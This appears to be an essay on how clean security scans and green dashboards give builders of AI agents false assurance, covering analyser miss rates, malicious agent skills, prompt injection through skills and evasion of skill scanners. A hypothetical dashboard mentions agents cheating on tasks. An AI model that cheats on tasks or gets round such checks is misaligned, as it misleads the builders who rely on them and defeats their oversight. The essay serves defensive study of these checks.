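Suppose 30% of builders grant an agent production credentials with no scan, 45% do so after a clean scan, and 33% do so when the clean result also states the scan's limits. The clean scan would raise the share by 15 percentage points, and stating the limits would lower it by 12. A study would need about 160 builders in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the first difference, and about 250 in each group for the same chance of detecting the second.

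A scan could still reduce damage overall even if builders give agents more freedom after seeing a clean result. To measure how much of the benefit is lost, researchers could run the agent in simulated companies containing hazards, only some of which the scanner can catch. Suppose the agent causes an average of ten days of damage under the settings chosen by the group that saw no scan, and six days under the same settings when the scanner removes what it can find. If the agent causes an average of seven days of damage with the scanner under the settings chosen after a clean scan, the change in settings has cancelled one of the four days saved, an offset of 25%.

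No published experiment appears to have tested whether builders give agents more freedom after adopting a check. The closest is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, in a session of about 11 minutes. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of these seven. In another group, a model screened the actions first and referred ten to the participant, including all seven. This group approved 46.1% of the seven. The difference of about six percentage points could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error would be about eight points even if every decision were independent.

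A third group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They mostly chose to be asked each time, and approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that came up for approval. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, but the rules also determined which requests they saw, so Yan doesn't attribute the higher approval rate to writing them. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, although the third group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed everything. No participant saw a scan result or decided what access the assistant should have.

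## Whether developers overrate what security tools catch

A developer who gives an agent more access after a clean scan may be making a sensible trade, provided she knows roughly how much the scanner misses. Suppose Ines triples her agent's exposure because she thinks her scanner misses 10% of dangerous items. If nobody reviewed those items before, she expects harm to fall to 30% of its old level. If the scanner actually misses half of them, harm rises to 150% of its old level, and the extra exposure offsets 200% of the scanner's benefit instead of the 22% she expected.

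There is little direct evidence on what builders of AI agents believe about their scanners. But software developers have long used static analysers, which examine code without running it and report possible vulnerabilities. Researchers have studied both what developers expect of these tools and what the tools catch.

### What developers expect

For *False negative*, Ami, Moran and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 practitioners whose products ranged from car sensors to banking software. They first ran a survey to help design the interviews and received 39 complete and valid responses. Of these respondents, 26 combined automated and manual analysis. Almost all expected a flawed tool to have at most a moderate effect on their own software.

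The interviewees expected tools to miss some problems, such as those that appear only when a program runs, but believed that a tool catches everything within the scope it claims to cover. One engineer said this confidence was "based on belief" and pointed to the tools' user ratings. Ami and colleagues describe the finding as a belief that tools "should or do" catch the flaws within their scope, which doesn't separate what developers think tools should do from what they think tools actually do. A developer could insist that a scanner should detect every exposed key while suspecting that hers doesn't.

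Most interviewees had little basis for accurately estimating what their tools catch. Only one, the engineer who worked on car sensors, described choosing a tool by systematic testing. The engineer's team started with 10 to 15 analysers, narrowed them to four and ran those on its own benchmark. Six others chose solely on popularity, good documentation or ease of use. Interviewees who knew of public benchmarks generally distrusted them, seeing them as too simple or biased towards the vendors who had helped write them.

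Nearly all of Ami's interviewees said they would rather have false alarms than misses. The car sensor engineer would not mind ten false alarms but said that a miss "is going to kill you". Some would accept a tool even if 80% or more of its warnings were false. This is hard to reconcile with *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024), a review of 89 papers, more than two thirds of which named false alarms as a problem. Even one of Ami's interviewees had told an employer that a tool with 80% false alarms was a waste of time.

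People may prefer a noisy tool and still stop using it. Developers notice the time they waste on a false alarm, but a missed flaw causes them no trouble until someone finds it. They can therefore overrate an analyser that reports little.

With few exceptions, participants recalled no harm from a tool's flaws, and they expected human reviewers to catch whatever it missed. An engineer at a large company said people were also unconcerned because nobody there reports misses or checks for them. Ami and colleagues conclude that developers may use these tools "in a state of denial", a strong phrase for a finding they support mainly with this engineer's account.

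Developers who discover that a tool has missed a vulnerability often don't tell the vendor. Reporting is extra work, and sending in the code may breach confidentiality. Some had reported flaws before and either got no response or had to argue at length that the flaws were real. As a result, other customers go on trusting the tool.

Ami and colleagues see a paradox in developers using analysers because human reviewers have blind spots, then relying on human reviewers to find what the analysers miss. The arrangement can still work if analysers and reviewers miss different vulnerabilities. If an analyser misses half of all vulnerabilities and a reviewer independently misses half, only a quarter get through. But if the reviewer looks only where the analyser has raised a warning, the half that the analyser missed will get through.

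The interviews contain little about risk-taking, and none of the 17 findings concerns a team that released riskier software because a scan had come back clean. At the car sensor company, managers took a risk by skipping the check altogether. They decided not to run either of two analysers on a minor fix, and a vulnerability that static analysis could have caught cost a couple of million. Ami and colleagues do not claim that their interviewees represent developers in general.

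### What the analysers miss

Recent tests strongly suggest that a clean result from a security tool does not mean the code is secure. Two widely used analysers are CodeQL, which can trace how data moves through a program, and Semgrep, which matches patterns in the source text. *QLCoder* (2025), *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) and *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) report new tests of one or both. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) and *CASTLE* (2025) cite results from earlier studies.

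| Reported in | Analyser | Test set | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *QLCoder* | CodeQL | 130 known vulnerabilities | 80% |
| *Persistent Human Feedback* | CodeQL | AI-generated code | 66% |
| *Persistent Human Feedback* | Semgrep | AI-generated code | 46% |
| *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* | Semgrep | Vulnerable and fixed C and C++ code | 53% |
| *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient*, citing earlier work | Six C analysers | 192 known vulnerabilities in 27 real programs | 47–80% |
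| *CASTLE*, citing earlier work | Standard tools | Not stated | 74–89%, or 55% with extra rules |

*QLCoder* presents a method that competes with CodeQL, which is a reason to choose a test on which CodeQL does badly. Still, even the lowest miss rate in the table is 46%.

A miss rate can also make a tool look better than it is, because an analyser that raises warnings at random will still flag some vulnerable code. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable cases and 47.9% of the fixed ones. About half of all the cases were vulnerable, as were 51% of those Semgrep did not flag. However, telling vulnerable code from its fixed version is an unusually hard test, and some warnings on the fixed code may have pointed to other real problems.

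The result was less extreme in the test on AI-generated code, where human reviewers judged 39% of the samples vulnerable. The published figures imply that about 32% of the samples CodeQL passed were vulnerable, and about 30% of those Semgrep passed. A sample that passed was therefore seven to nine percentage points less likely to be vulnerable than the samples overall. The researchers looked for only one designated weakness in each sample, so the share with any flaw could be higher.

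These results don't directly refute what Ami's interviewees believed, because an analyser could miss 80% of a test set and still catch everything it has a rule for. The best evidence against the narrower belief is an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which they cite in *False negative*. It tested well-regarded detectors of cryptographic mistakes and found previously unknown flaws that kept them from detecting ones they were supposed to catch.

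Developers may also struggle to find out a tool's scope. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveys 246 analysers from the research literature. Most of these target a small set of well-known weaknesses, and many of the papers presenting them report no limitations. A developer who means to trust a tool only within its scope, but doesn't know what that scope is, may end up relying on it for everything.

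### Whether reviewers keep looking

A security tool's high miss rate matters less if human reviewers search for vulnerabilities independently. Several studies have examined what happens to code review after a team adopts automation, including continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests each proposed change.

In *The silent helper*, Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020) studied 685 GitHub projects that had adopted a continuous integration service. Developers discussed pull requests less after adoption, and a drop in the number of updates to those requests could not explain the change. Reviewers may have left some of their job to the tests, which would be substitution, or they may just have stopped needing to write comments like "this doesn't compile", which would be harmless.

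Developers' accounts support the second reading. In *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023), some say that continuous integration lets reviewers concentrate on logic, security and design, and one says that reviews don't start until the tests have passed. Waiting for the tests could explain why Rahman and Roy (2018), in *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, found that successful builds were more likely to attract new reviewers.

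Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues (2021), in *Quality Gatekeepers*, examined 1,194 open-source projects that had adopted a bot that comments on test coverage, the share of the code that automated tests run. Their model implies that the number of merged pull requests rose by about 10% at adoption, while the number closed without merging fell by about 15%. Risk compensation could explain this if maintainers saw a reassuring percentage and accepted changes they would once have questioned. But the bots also show contributors which lines lack tests, so more pull requests may have been merged because contributors added the missing tests.

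The effect on discussion was small. Comments on merged pull requests rose by about 2% when projects adopted code review bots, then fell by about 0.2% a month relative to the earlier trend, which roughly offset the rise after a year. Never Work in Theory's *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (2021) adds that the researchers could not see email or private messages, where some of the discussion may have moved.

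Wessel and colleagues also asked 12 developers to explain the results. Eight mentioned greater confidence in the process, and one of them thought developers could become "a bit overdependent on bots". The researchers had just described the pattern to them, so their explanations are informed guesses. The study did not measure whether the merged code had more defects, so it can't establish whether the extra merging was risky.

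Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment on how automated comments steer a reviewer. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs in which the researchers had planted problems, including duplicated code and logic bugs. The developers worked alone in a third of the reviews and started from a review by ChatGPT in another third. In the rest, they started from a complete list of the planted problems, which the researchers passed off as automatically generated.

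ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as those who worked alone. If the developers using ChatGPT's reviews had searched the rest of the code as well as unaided reviewers did, they should have reached about 70%. They seem to have found roughly a fifth, at most, of the problems ChatGPT had missed. This estimate is rough because it mixes an average with a median, and ChatGPT may have missed the hardest problems. But reviewers working alone also commented on more lines of code, 484 compared with 371.

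The developers who had ChatGPT's review spent as much time as the others and were no more confident in the result, so this was neither risk compensation nor substitution of the tool for human review in the usual sense. But checking ChatGPT's comments took up time they could have spent on their own search. This undermines the confidence that Ami's interviewees placed in manual review, because reviewers can catch what a tool misses only by looking where it has found nothing.

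The experiment used ChatGPT with GPT-4, and current models would find far more of the planted problems. Developers given the complete list usually reported every problem on it, so a better tool would have improved their reviews, but it might not have made them search more widely for problems it still missed.

Newer studies have mostly observed developers or asked for their opinions. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two assistants at the Swedish company WirelessCar, one that presents its review at the start and one that answers questions on request. Developers generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Tufano and colleagues would instead suggest showing the automated review only after the reviewer has submitted comments.

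The clearest case of substitution comes from *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which cites a mid-sized company whose managers told developers to double their output with AI. The amount of code awaiting review rose to match, and AI review largely replaced human review. The cause was overload, which could produce this shift even if nobody overrated the AI reviewer.

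Developers also seem to be reviewing code less closely in open-source projects for AI research and development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds less human review as signs of AI-written code increase, and fewer comments per thousand lines even on changes that show no sign of AI use. Changes with signs of AI use were a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor. The figures don't show whether reviewers were relying on automated checks, feeling safer or facing too much code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists controlled studies of reviewers' automation bias and fatigue as future work.

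### From preventing flaws to catching them later

AI coding assistants may be leaving more security problems for reviewers to catch. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers, then watched participants use an AI assistant on security-sensitive coding tasks. No participant put a security requirement in the first prompt, not even those who had just described the relevant danger in the interview. They tended to consider security only after the code was written, when security had to compete with deadlines.

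An engineer who leaves a known danger out of the prompt may not be overrating the assistant, because she may intend to check the code later. But participants trusted routine code and security-critical code to a similar degree, which suggests that they were not adjusting their care to the stakes. Years of experience did not reliably predict who did better. Because the study had no comparison group working without AI, the claim that security thinking has moved depends partly on the engineers' memories of their earlier habits.

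Some participants had devised their own precautions. They restricted what the agent could do, wrote prompt templates that covered security, or asked the assistant at the end whether any security concerns remained. Restricting the agent is the opposite of risk compensation. Asking the assistant about remaining concerns works like an informal scan, and a reassuring answer could create the same false assurance as a clean scan result.

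Bappy and colleagues also cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. This is a direct example of false assurance, but the tool wrote code, and people may be more sceptical of a tool that only inspects it.

### Ordinary computer users

Research on ordinary users comes closer to measuring risk-taking. In *It's All About the Benjamins* (2011), Christin, Egelman and colleagues offered people online a payment to download and run a program without telling them what it did. Of those who viewed the task, 22% ran the program when the payment was one cent and 43% when it was a dollar. The program was harmless and recorded whether the computer had security software and whether malware was running.

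Of the 766 participants with security software, 17.6% had malware, compared with 11.6% of the 199 without it. Risk compensation could explain this if people who felt protected ran more suspicious programs, but some people may have installed the software because of an earlier infection. The sample also includes only people who had just run an unknown program for money, and the difference is barely statistically significant. The effect of payment is much clearer. People took more risk when they were offered more money, even though their protection hadn't changed. Similarly, Ines might grant production access because a backlog of bugs has made that access more valuable.

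In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein tested how feeling in control affects what students disclose. In one experiment, they asked students for personal information for a profile on a new university website. They told some that the site would publish every profile and others that it would publish a random half. The second group faced half the chance of exposure but disclosed less, apparently because random selection made them feel less in control of publication. In another experiment, students who could explicitly allow or refuse publication of their answers were more willing to answer sensitive questions.

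The students who disclosed more did so because they controlled publication, even though they had no control over what strangers would do with the information afterwards. There was no check involved, so they could not have misjudged how often it missed problems. A similar sense of control could reassure a builder who chooses an agent's permissions one by one, just as writing their own rules may have reassured some of Yan's participants.

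Software developers are therefore likely to have false assurance about security tools. Many trust analysers they have never tested, and those analysers miss around half of known vulnerabilities or more. But in none of these studies did researchers ask developers to estimate a tool's miss rate and compare their answers with the real one. The evidence that false assurance leads developers to take more risks is weaker. The experiments that randomly varied people's sense of control and then measured the risks they took were about students' privacy. The closest result from software is a rise in merged pull requests, which may simply reflect better code. Ines probably expects too much of her scanner, but she might not withhold the production credentials even if she knew its true miss rate.

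## What a clean scan or a green dashboard tells a builder

Before Ines installed her database add-on, she ran a scanner that found nothing wrong with it. That result should lower her estimate of the chance that the add-on is malicious. How much it should fall depends on how common malicious add-ons are, how many of them the scanner misses, and how often it flags harmless ones.

### What skill scanners examine

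Cisco's *Skill Scanner*, a free tool, compares a skill's files with a library of known attack patterns. It can also trace how data moves through the skill's scripts, for example from a password file to a network request. Optionally, a language model reads the instructions and scripts and assesses what they are meant to do.

None of these methods handles context well. Shell access is reasonable for a deployment tool and alarming in a recipe finder, but a pattern match treats both the same. Legitimate skills also sometimes behave suspiciously. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* describes a script in Anthropic's skills for Office documents that loads extra compiled code into another program. The security firm finds it hard to imagine more suspicious behaviour, but the script is most likely a workaround for sandbox restrictions.

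A scan before installation covers only what is in the package at that moment. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, scanned skills from ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw agents. About 2.9% depended on outside code or instructions that could change after the scan, and 17.7% read outside content, such as forum posts, that might contain a prompt injection. The package itself can also change after the scan. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven abandoned code repositories. A stranger could have taken over these repositories, so the researchers reserved the account names.

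### How far a clean result lowers the risk

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk confirmed by hand that 76 of 3,984 skills (about 1.9%) were malicious. This is a lower bound for that sample, because they reviewed only some of the skills their scanner had flagged and none that it had missed.

Suppose Ines's scanner catches 80% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Both rates are assumptions. Applied to Snyk's sample, they give these results:

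| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 61 | 15 | 76 |
| Harmless | 195 | 3,713 | 3,908 |
| Total | 256 | 3,728 | 3,984 |

Of the 3,728 skills that scan clean, 15 (about 0.4%) are malicious. A clean result therefore makes a skill almost four fifths less likely to be malicious than it was before the scan. About three quarters of the warnings are false alarms, even though the scanner flags only one harmless skill in twenty.

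If a share p of skills is malicious, the chance of getting at least one among n skills is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A builder who installs five unscanned skills has about a 9% chance of installing at least one bad skill. If the scanner makes her comfortable installing 50 skills that pass the scan, her chance rises to about 18%. She could install about 23 such skills before her risk returned to 9%. This is close to the 25 allowed by the break-even rule, which permits a fivefold increase when the scanner misses 20% of bad skills.

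The formula assumes that each skill is an independent draw, but malicious skills come in batches. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public sources and found that two accounts had published 81% of them. Someone who installs only from publishers she knows probably starts well below 1.9%.

The starting rate also varies between samples. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks were malicious. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that the marketplace's automated review judged 206 of 67,453 skills (0.3%) malicious in a May 2026 snapshot. The table applies the same assumed scanner to all three rates.

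| Source of the starting rate | Malicious before scanning | Malicious after a clean scan | At least one among 50 clean skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's automated verdicts | 0.3% | 0.06% | 3% |
| Snyk's confirmed cases | 1.9% | 0.4% | 18% |
| Bitdefender's early estimate | 17% | 4.1% | 88% |

If Bitdefender's figure is right, a skill from those first weeks that passed a scan was about twice as likely to be malicious as an unscanned skill from Snyk's sample.

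Even an excellent scan of the add-on is little help to Ines in deciding whether to give her agent production credentials. Suppose she estimates a 10% chance a year that the agent damages the live database by an honest mistake. Adding a 1.9% chance that the add-on is malicious brings the total risk to about 11.7%. A clean scan lowers this only to about 10.4%, because it doesn't address the agent's own mistakes. If she grants access because "the scan was clean", she is acting as if the scan had ruled out most of the risk, when it ruled out about a tenth.

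### How real scanners perform

The assumed scanner is better than most real ones. Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills, most of which they had generated and confirmed in a sandbox, and on 4,000 popular skills that they treated as harmless. No configuration caught 80% of the full malicious set while flagging 5% or less of the popular skills. The table shows four of the configurations, with the risk that would remain after a clean result if 1.9% of skills were malicious.

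| Scanner | Caught, full set | Caught, real-world skills only | Harmless skills flagged | Risk after a clean result, full set | Risk after a clean result, real-world rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 22% | 88% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 29% | 77% | 2% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 87% | 74% | 16% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Cisco, with language model | 93% | 98% | 37% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

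VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many antivirus engines, caught 88% of the malicious real-world skills because 87% of them deliver ordinary malware. It caught 99% of those but only 3 of the 33 that steal credentials. If Ines is mainly worried about her production passwords, the relevant figure is the detection rate for credential theft, not the overall rate.

Snyk reports much better results for its own scanner. Its detectors for critical problems each caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of 100 popular ones. But Snyk had found those malicious skills by reviewing what the scanner flagged, so a high catch rate was almost guaranteed.

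False alarms are common in other tests too. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) counted any alert from Cisco's default scanner as a warning. By that measure, the scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. Adversa AI, a security company, ran seven scanners without their language models on 4,000 harmless skills. Six flagged between 8.6% and 62.4% of them, and the seventh flagged nothing, harmless or malicious.

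Many of these warnings have innocent explanations. In *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), the maintainers of a library for research agents report that 8 of its 11 skills with critical findings matched a known false alarm, in which a skill reads its own access key to call its own service. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) reports that, in most configurations of two scanners, 23% to 29% of warnings flagged instructions that make an agent more careful. A builder who edits a skill until every warning disappears could delete its safeguards.

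Running a skill in a sandbox before judging it can make the judgment more accurate. When Truong-Le and colleagues gave a language model only each skill's contents, it wrongly flagged 21 of 60 harmless skills and missed 26 of 80 malicious ones. When they added records from a sandbox run, it wrongly flagged 5 and missed 17. They warn that one uneventful run doesn't prove a skill harmless, since the run may never reach the harmful step.

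Scanners also give different results. Of the skills that Koc and colleagues studied, 35,600 had a warning from at least one of three scanners, but 82% of those had a warning from only one, and just 468 had warnings from all three. This is partly because the scanners check for different things. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that the marketplace judged malicious, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which checks more for excessive authority and poor disclosure, flagged 7%. Several of the researchers work for NVIDIA, and others work for the foundation behind OpenClaw.

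Holzbauer and colleagues found even less agreement among five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. The researchers then used a language model to compare the skills in 2,887 cases flagged by two scanners with the software projects around them. Only 15 still looked suspicious. The researchers checked only 18 of the projects by hand, so the exact count of 15 is less certain than the finding that most warnings are false.

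A second clean result is most useful when it comes from a scanner that examines something different from the first. If both scanners rely on the same list of patterns, the second adds almost nothing. Every additional scanner also produces its own false alarms.

A clean result from a poor scanner can be meaningless. Snyk's *Why Your “Skill Scanner” Is Just False Security (and Maybe Malware)* (2026) describes a test skill that posed as a deployment tool and sent the name of the user's computer to a remote server. Skill Defender, a community scanner, rated it "CLEAN" with no findings. It also rated itself "DANGEROUS", with 20 findings, because its own files contain the patterns it searches for. Snyk says another community scanner, SkillGuard, was itself malware.

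Snyk and Adversa both make scanners that compete with the ones they criticise, and Snyk's article ends by promoting its own. A single test skill can show that Skill Defender misses something obvious but can't establish its miss rate. Trail of Bits and Adversa both found that skills written to avoid detection often pass, so the measured catch rates may overstate how well a scanner works against an attacker who knows which one a builder uses. Trail of Bits advises organisations to choose trusted sources and pin the versions they install instead of leaving the judgement to a scanner.

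### What a single score leaves out

A dashboard makes these problems harder to see because it reduces many results to a colour or a percentage. Suppose Ines's agent passed 24 of its 25 tests, and the dashboard at her company shows 96%. The score would be the same whether the failure was a badly formatted log entry or a deleted backup. It also wouldn't show whether anyone had tested the agent on a live database.

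Test conditions can greatly change a scanner's score. When Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert, Cisco's scanner caught 91% of malicious skills but also flagged 55% of harmless ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it caught 2.5% of malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of harmless ones. That test used different skills, gave the scanner only each skill's main instruction file, and counted only alerts of high or critical severity. A dashboard could accurately show either set of results under the label "Cisco scanner".

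Scores from a tool's makers, or from a leaderboard, may not carry over to real skills. SkillFortify's makers generated 270 harmless skills to test it, and *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that it flagged none of them. The paper acknowledges that real skills would be harder. Wang and colleagues measured its false alarm rate at 49.9%. Adversa reports a similar rise for hackmyagent, which led a public leaderboard with a false alarm rate of 1.2%. A slightly later version flagged 43.8% of Adversa's 4,000 harmless skills, which were much longer and more varied than the leaderboard's examples.

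Rare failures are easy to miss even in a well-designed test. If an agent wipes a database once in every 1,000 runs, a test of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of showing no failure. The dashboard would then show green, but the builder would have learned very little about the failure they fear most.

Even a very low failure rate supports only some decisions. If a dashboard covering 25 scenarios shows that Agent A cheats on tasks in 0.8% of runs and Agent B in 60%, that is a good reason to choose Agent A for similar work. Anyone using Agent B could also reasonably check its claims of success much more closely.

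The 0.8% cheating rate is a weak reason to give Agent A production credentials. If every scenario had the same number of runs, an agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%. Ines's work might resemble that one scenario. Even if 0.8% were the right rate for her tasks, the agent would have about an 80% chance of cheating at least once in 200 runs. And an agent that never cheats can still misunderstand an instruction and delete the wrong bookings.

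In March 2005 an explosion at the oil company BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. An independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had mainly used injury rates to judge how well its American refineries controlled the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases. Those rates had been improving, and BP mistook the improvement for a sign that major hazards were under control. The panel found serious weaknesses in the control of those hazards at all five refineries.

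The injury figures could be accurate and still mislead, because they mostly reflect common accidents such as falls. A refinery can reduce falls while its equipment deteriorates, and may go years without an explosion. Ines's dashboard could mislead her similarly if it showed fewer exposed keys and failed builds every month while nobody tested whether she could restore the booking database. She would need a separate measure for that, such as the date of the last successful recovery drill.

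A badge can also attract the people who most need to look trustworthy. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2006), the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with privacy certificates sold by the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. He attributes this to lax checks, which let in dubious sites that had more to gain from a certificate than well-known sites did. Sites certified by BBBOnline, which had stricter requirements, did not show this pattern.

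A skill marketplace that let publishers choose whether to apply for a "scanned" badge could have the same problem. A stranger with a malicious skill would gain far more from the badge than a well-known software company would. If 8% of the skills submitted for the badge were malicious, then with the scanner assumed earlier, about 1.8% of those that earned it would still be malicious. That is almost the same as the 1.9% among all the skills in Snyk's sample before any scan.

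## How to word tool results so that they do not give false assurance

Gen Agent Trust Hub's *Security Scanning Tools* (2026), an audit page on the skill marketplace skills.sh, gives a skill the status "Pass" and the risk level "SAFE". The reason given lower on the page is "No files were provided for analysis." A builder who sees only the label will probably infer that someone inspected the skill and found nothing wrong. But the scanner would have returned the same result whatever the missing files contained, so the label shouldn't change her estimate of the risk.

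Cisco is more careful in the documentation for its Skill Scanner, where it warns that "No findings ≠ no risk" and that the tool "does not certify security". But the sample code on the same page tests a value called "is_safe", so a developer who copies it into a program gets the reassuring name without the warning.

ClawHub put a similar warning in its instructions to the language model that reviewed its skills, where few builders will see it. CertiK's *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary* quotes the instructions: "You are not a malware classifier. You are an incoherence detector." The model's main job was to judge whether a skill's behaviour fits its stated purpose. The instructions explained that "Benign" does not mean "safe", but the builder saw the word "Benign" without that explanation.

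An unfinished check can also look like a clean one. CertiK, a security company with its own skill scanner, uploaded a skill to ClawHub containing a flaw that let an outsider run commands on the user's computer. The skill installed without a meaningful warning, even though ClawHub's own review had rated it suspicious and VirusTotal had not finished scanning it. OpenClaw's *Security audits* lists "Pending" and "Error" as statuses separate from "Pass". But when ClawHub has no counts from VirusTotal's antivirus engines, the audit page prints "No VirusTotal findings", which a reader could easily take for a clean result.

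### Experiments on wording

Clinics have the same problem with screening results. *Psychological costs of inadequate cervical smear test results* reports that almost a quarter of women with a normal result wrongly believed it meant they definitely did not have cervical cancer. In an earlier questionnaire experiment, published in the BMJ in 2001, Marteau and colleagues found that more women understood that a normal smear means a low risk, not zero risk, when the result included a sentence about residual risk. That is encouraging for anyone who writes scan reports, although understanding a result better doesn't necessarily change what a person does next.

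Women whose result was "inadequate", meaning the laboratory could not read the sample, were more anxious and concerned. The study was observational, so the result may not have caused all the anxiety. Still, if a scanner starts reporting "not checked", some of its users will probably worry, including many whose skills are harmless.

Another experiment concerns the padlock that browsers show beside a web address. The padlock means that nobody can read or alter the data travelling between the browser and the site, whether or not the site is honest. In *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022), researchers at Google showed 1,880 American Chrome users a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. They randomly assigned each person to see the padlock, a neutral settings icon in its place, or no icon.

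Only 11% of respondents gave the padlock its correct meaning and nothing more. Another 59% expected a secure connection along with other protections, and 30% expected only the other protections. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with an order. The share fell to 53% with the neutral icon and 50% with none. The order was imaginary, and people who had seen padlocks for years may have read its absence as a warning. The experiment therefore measures what happens when an expected badge disappears, and a new badge might have a smaller effect. (A later British study found even less understanding. According to Carroll, in *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?*, only 5% of adults knew what it meant.)

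Google had already begun to remove Chrome's reassuring signs. Schechter (2018), in *Evolving Chrome's security indicators*, announced that Chrome would drop the word "Secure" that September and warn people more strongly about unencrypted pages. The reasoning was that users should expect the web to be safe and see a warning only when something is wrong. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) then announced that the neutral icon would replace the padlock. It cites the 11% figure and notes that nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, also show the padlock.

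Chrome could leave secure connections unmarked because it can determine with certainty whether a connection is encrypted, and by 2023 more than 95% of the pages it loaded on Windows used encrypted connections. A skill scanner can't determine with certainty whether a skill is safe. Its makers can also drop the green badge, but if the scanner then shows nothing when it finds no problems, builders may take that as approval.

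Evidence from AI tools is thinner. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory study by a school student, 52 people rated short passages of advice with a disclaimer in various positions or none. Position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, against 3.40 for the highest-rated version, so the question can't have measured influence well. More usefully, one participant commented that they were more confident in the AI because the disclaimer made it seem aware of its limits.

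*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) tested how 34 participants responded to AI recommendations to accept or reject a code change. The most elaborate explanations led to the most trust, yet participants who saw them rejected more of the AI's recommendations, perhaps because the detail gave them something to disagree with. If so, a result that explains what the scanner did could lead developers to trust the scanner more but rely on it less.

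### What an honest result contains

A builder who wants to know how far a clean result lowers her risk needs the chance that the scanner would have missed a problem. That depends on how much it examined as well as how well it examined it. If c is the chance that the harmful part is in something the scanner examines, and m is its miss rate on what it examines, then

overall miss rate = 1 − c × (1 − m)

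A scanner that examines the places where 70% of harmful content would be, and misses 20% of the harmful content there, misses 44% overall. For the empty skill on skills.sh, coverage was 0% and the miss rate was 100%.

A result should begin by stating what the scanner examined and what it did not. Some ClawHub pages already do this. In one audit, ClawHub (2026) lists the material under review and adds that the reviewer does not execute the skill. ClawHub's *ClawLens* reports that one scanner "was not run" and gives the reason. OpenClaw also discloses that Tencent's scanner cannot inspect compiled Python files, and it rejects skills that contain them until Tencent fixes the problem.

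The result then gives the measured miss rate and the test set that produced it. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Cisco's scanner missed 64% of the malicious ones when it used only fixed rules, and between 5% and 12% when it also used a language model, depending on the model. In one set of attacks written in plain language instead of code, the rules alone missed 92.5%. Wang and colleagues ran the scanner without a language model on their own benchmark, and it missed 93.5%. Ines can't use these figures unless she knows whether her scan used a language model.

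A scan result's date and versions matter because the skill, the scanner and the model behind it can all change. *Scientific Agent Skills* limits its published review to a scan on 27 July 2026. It reports that none of the scan's 33 critical findings was confirmed on checking, but it doesn't apply that conclusion to the 34 critical findings in the version described in the paper.

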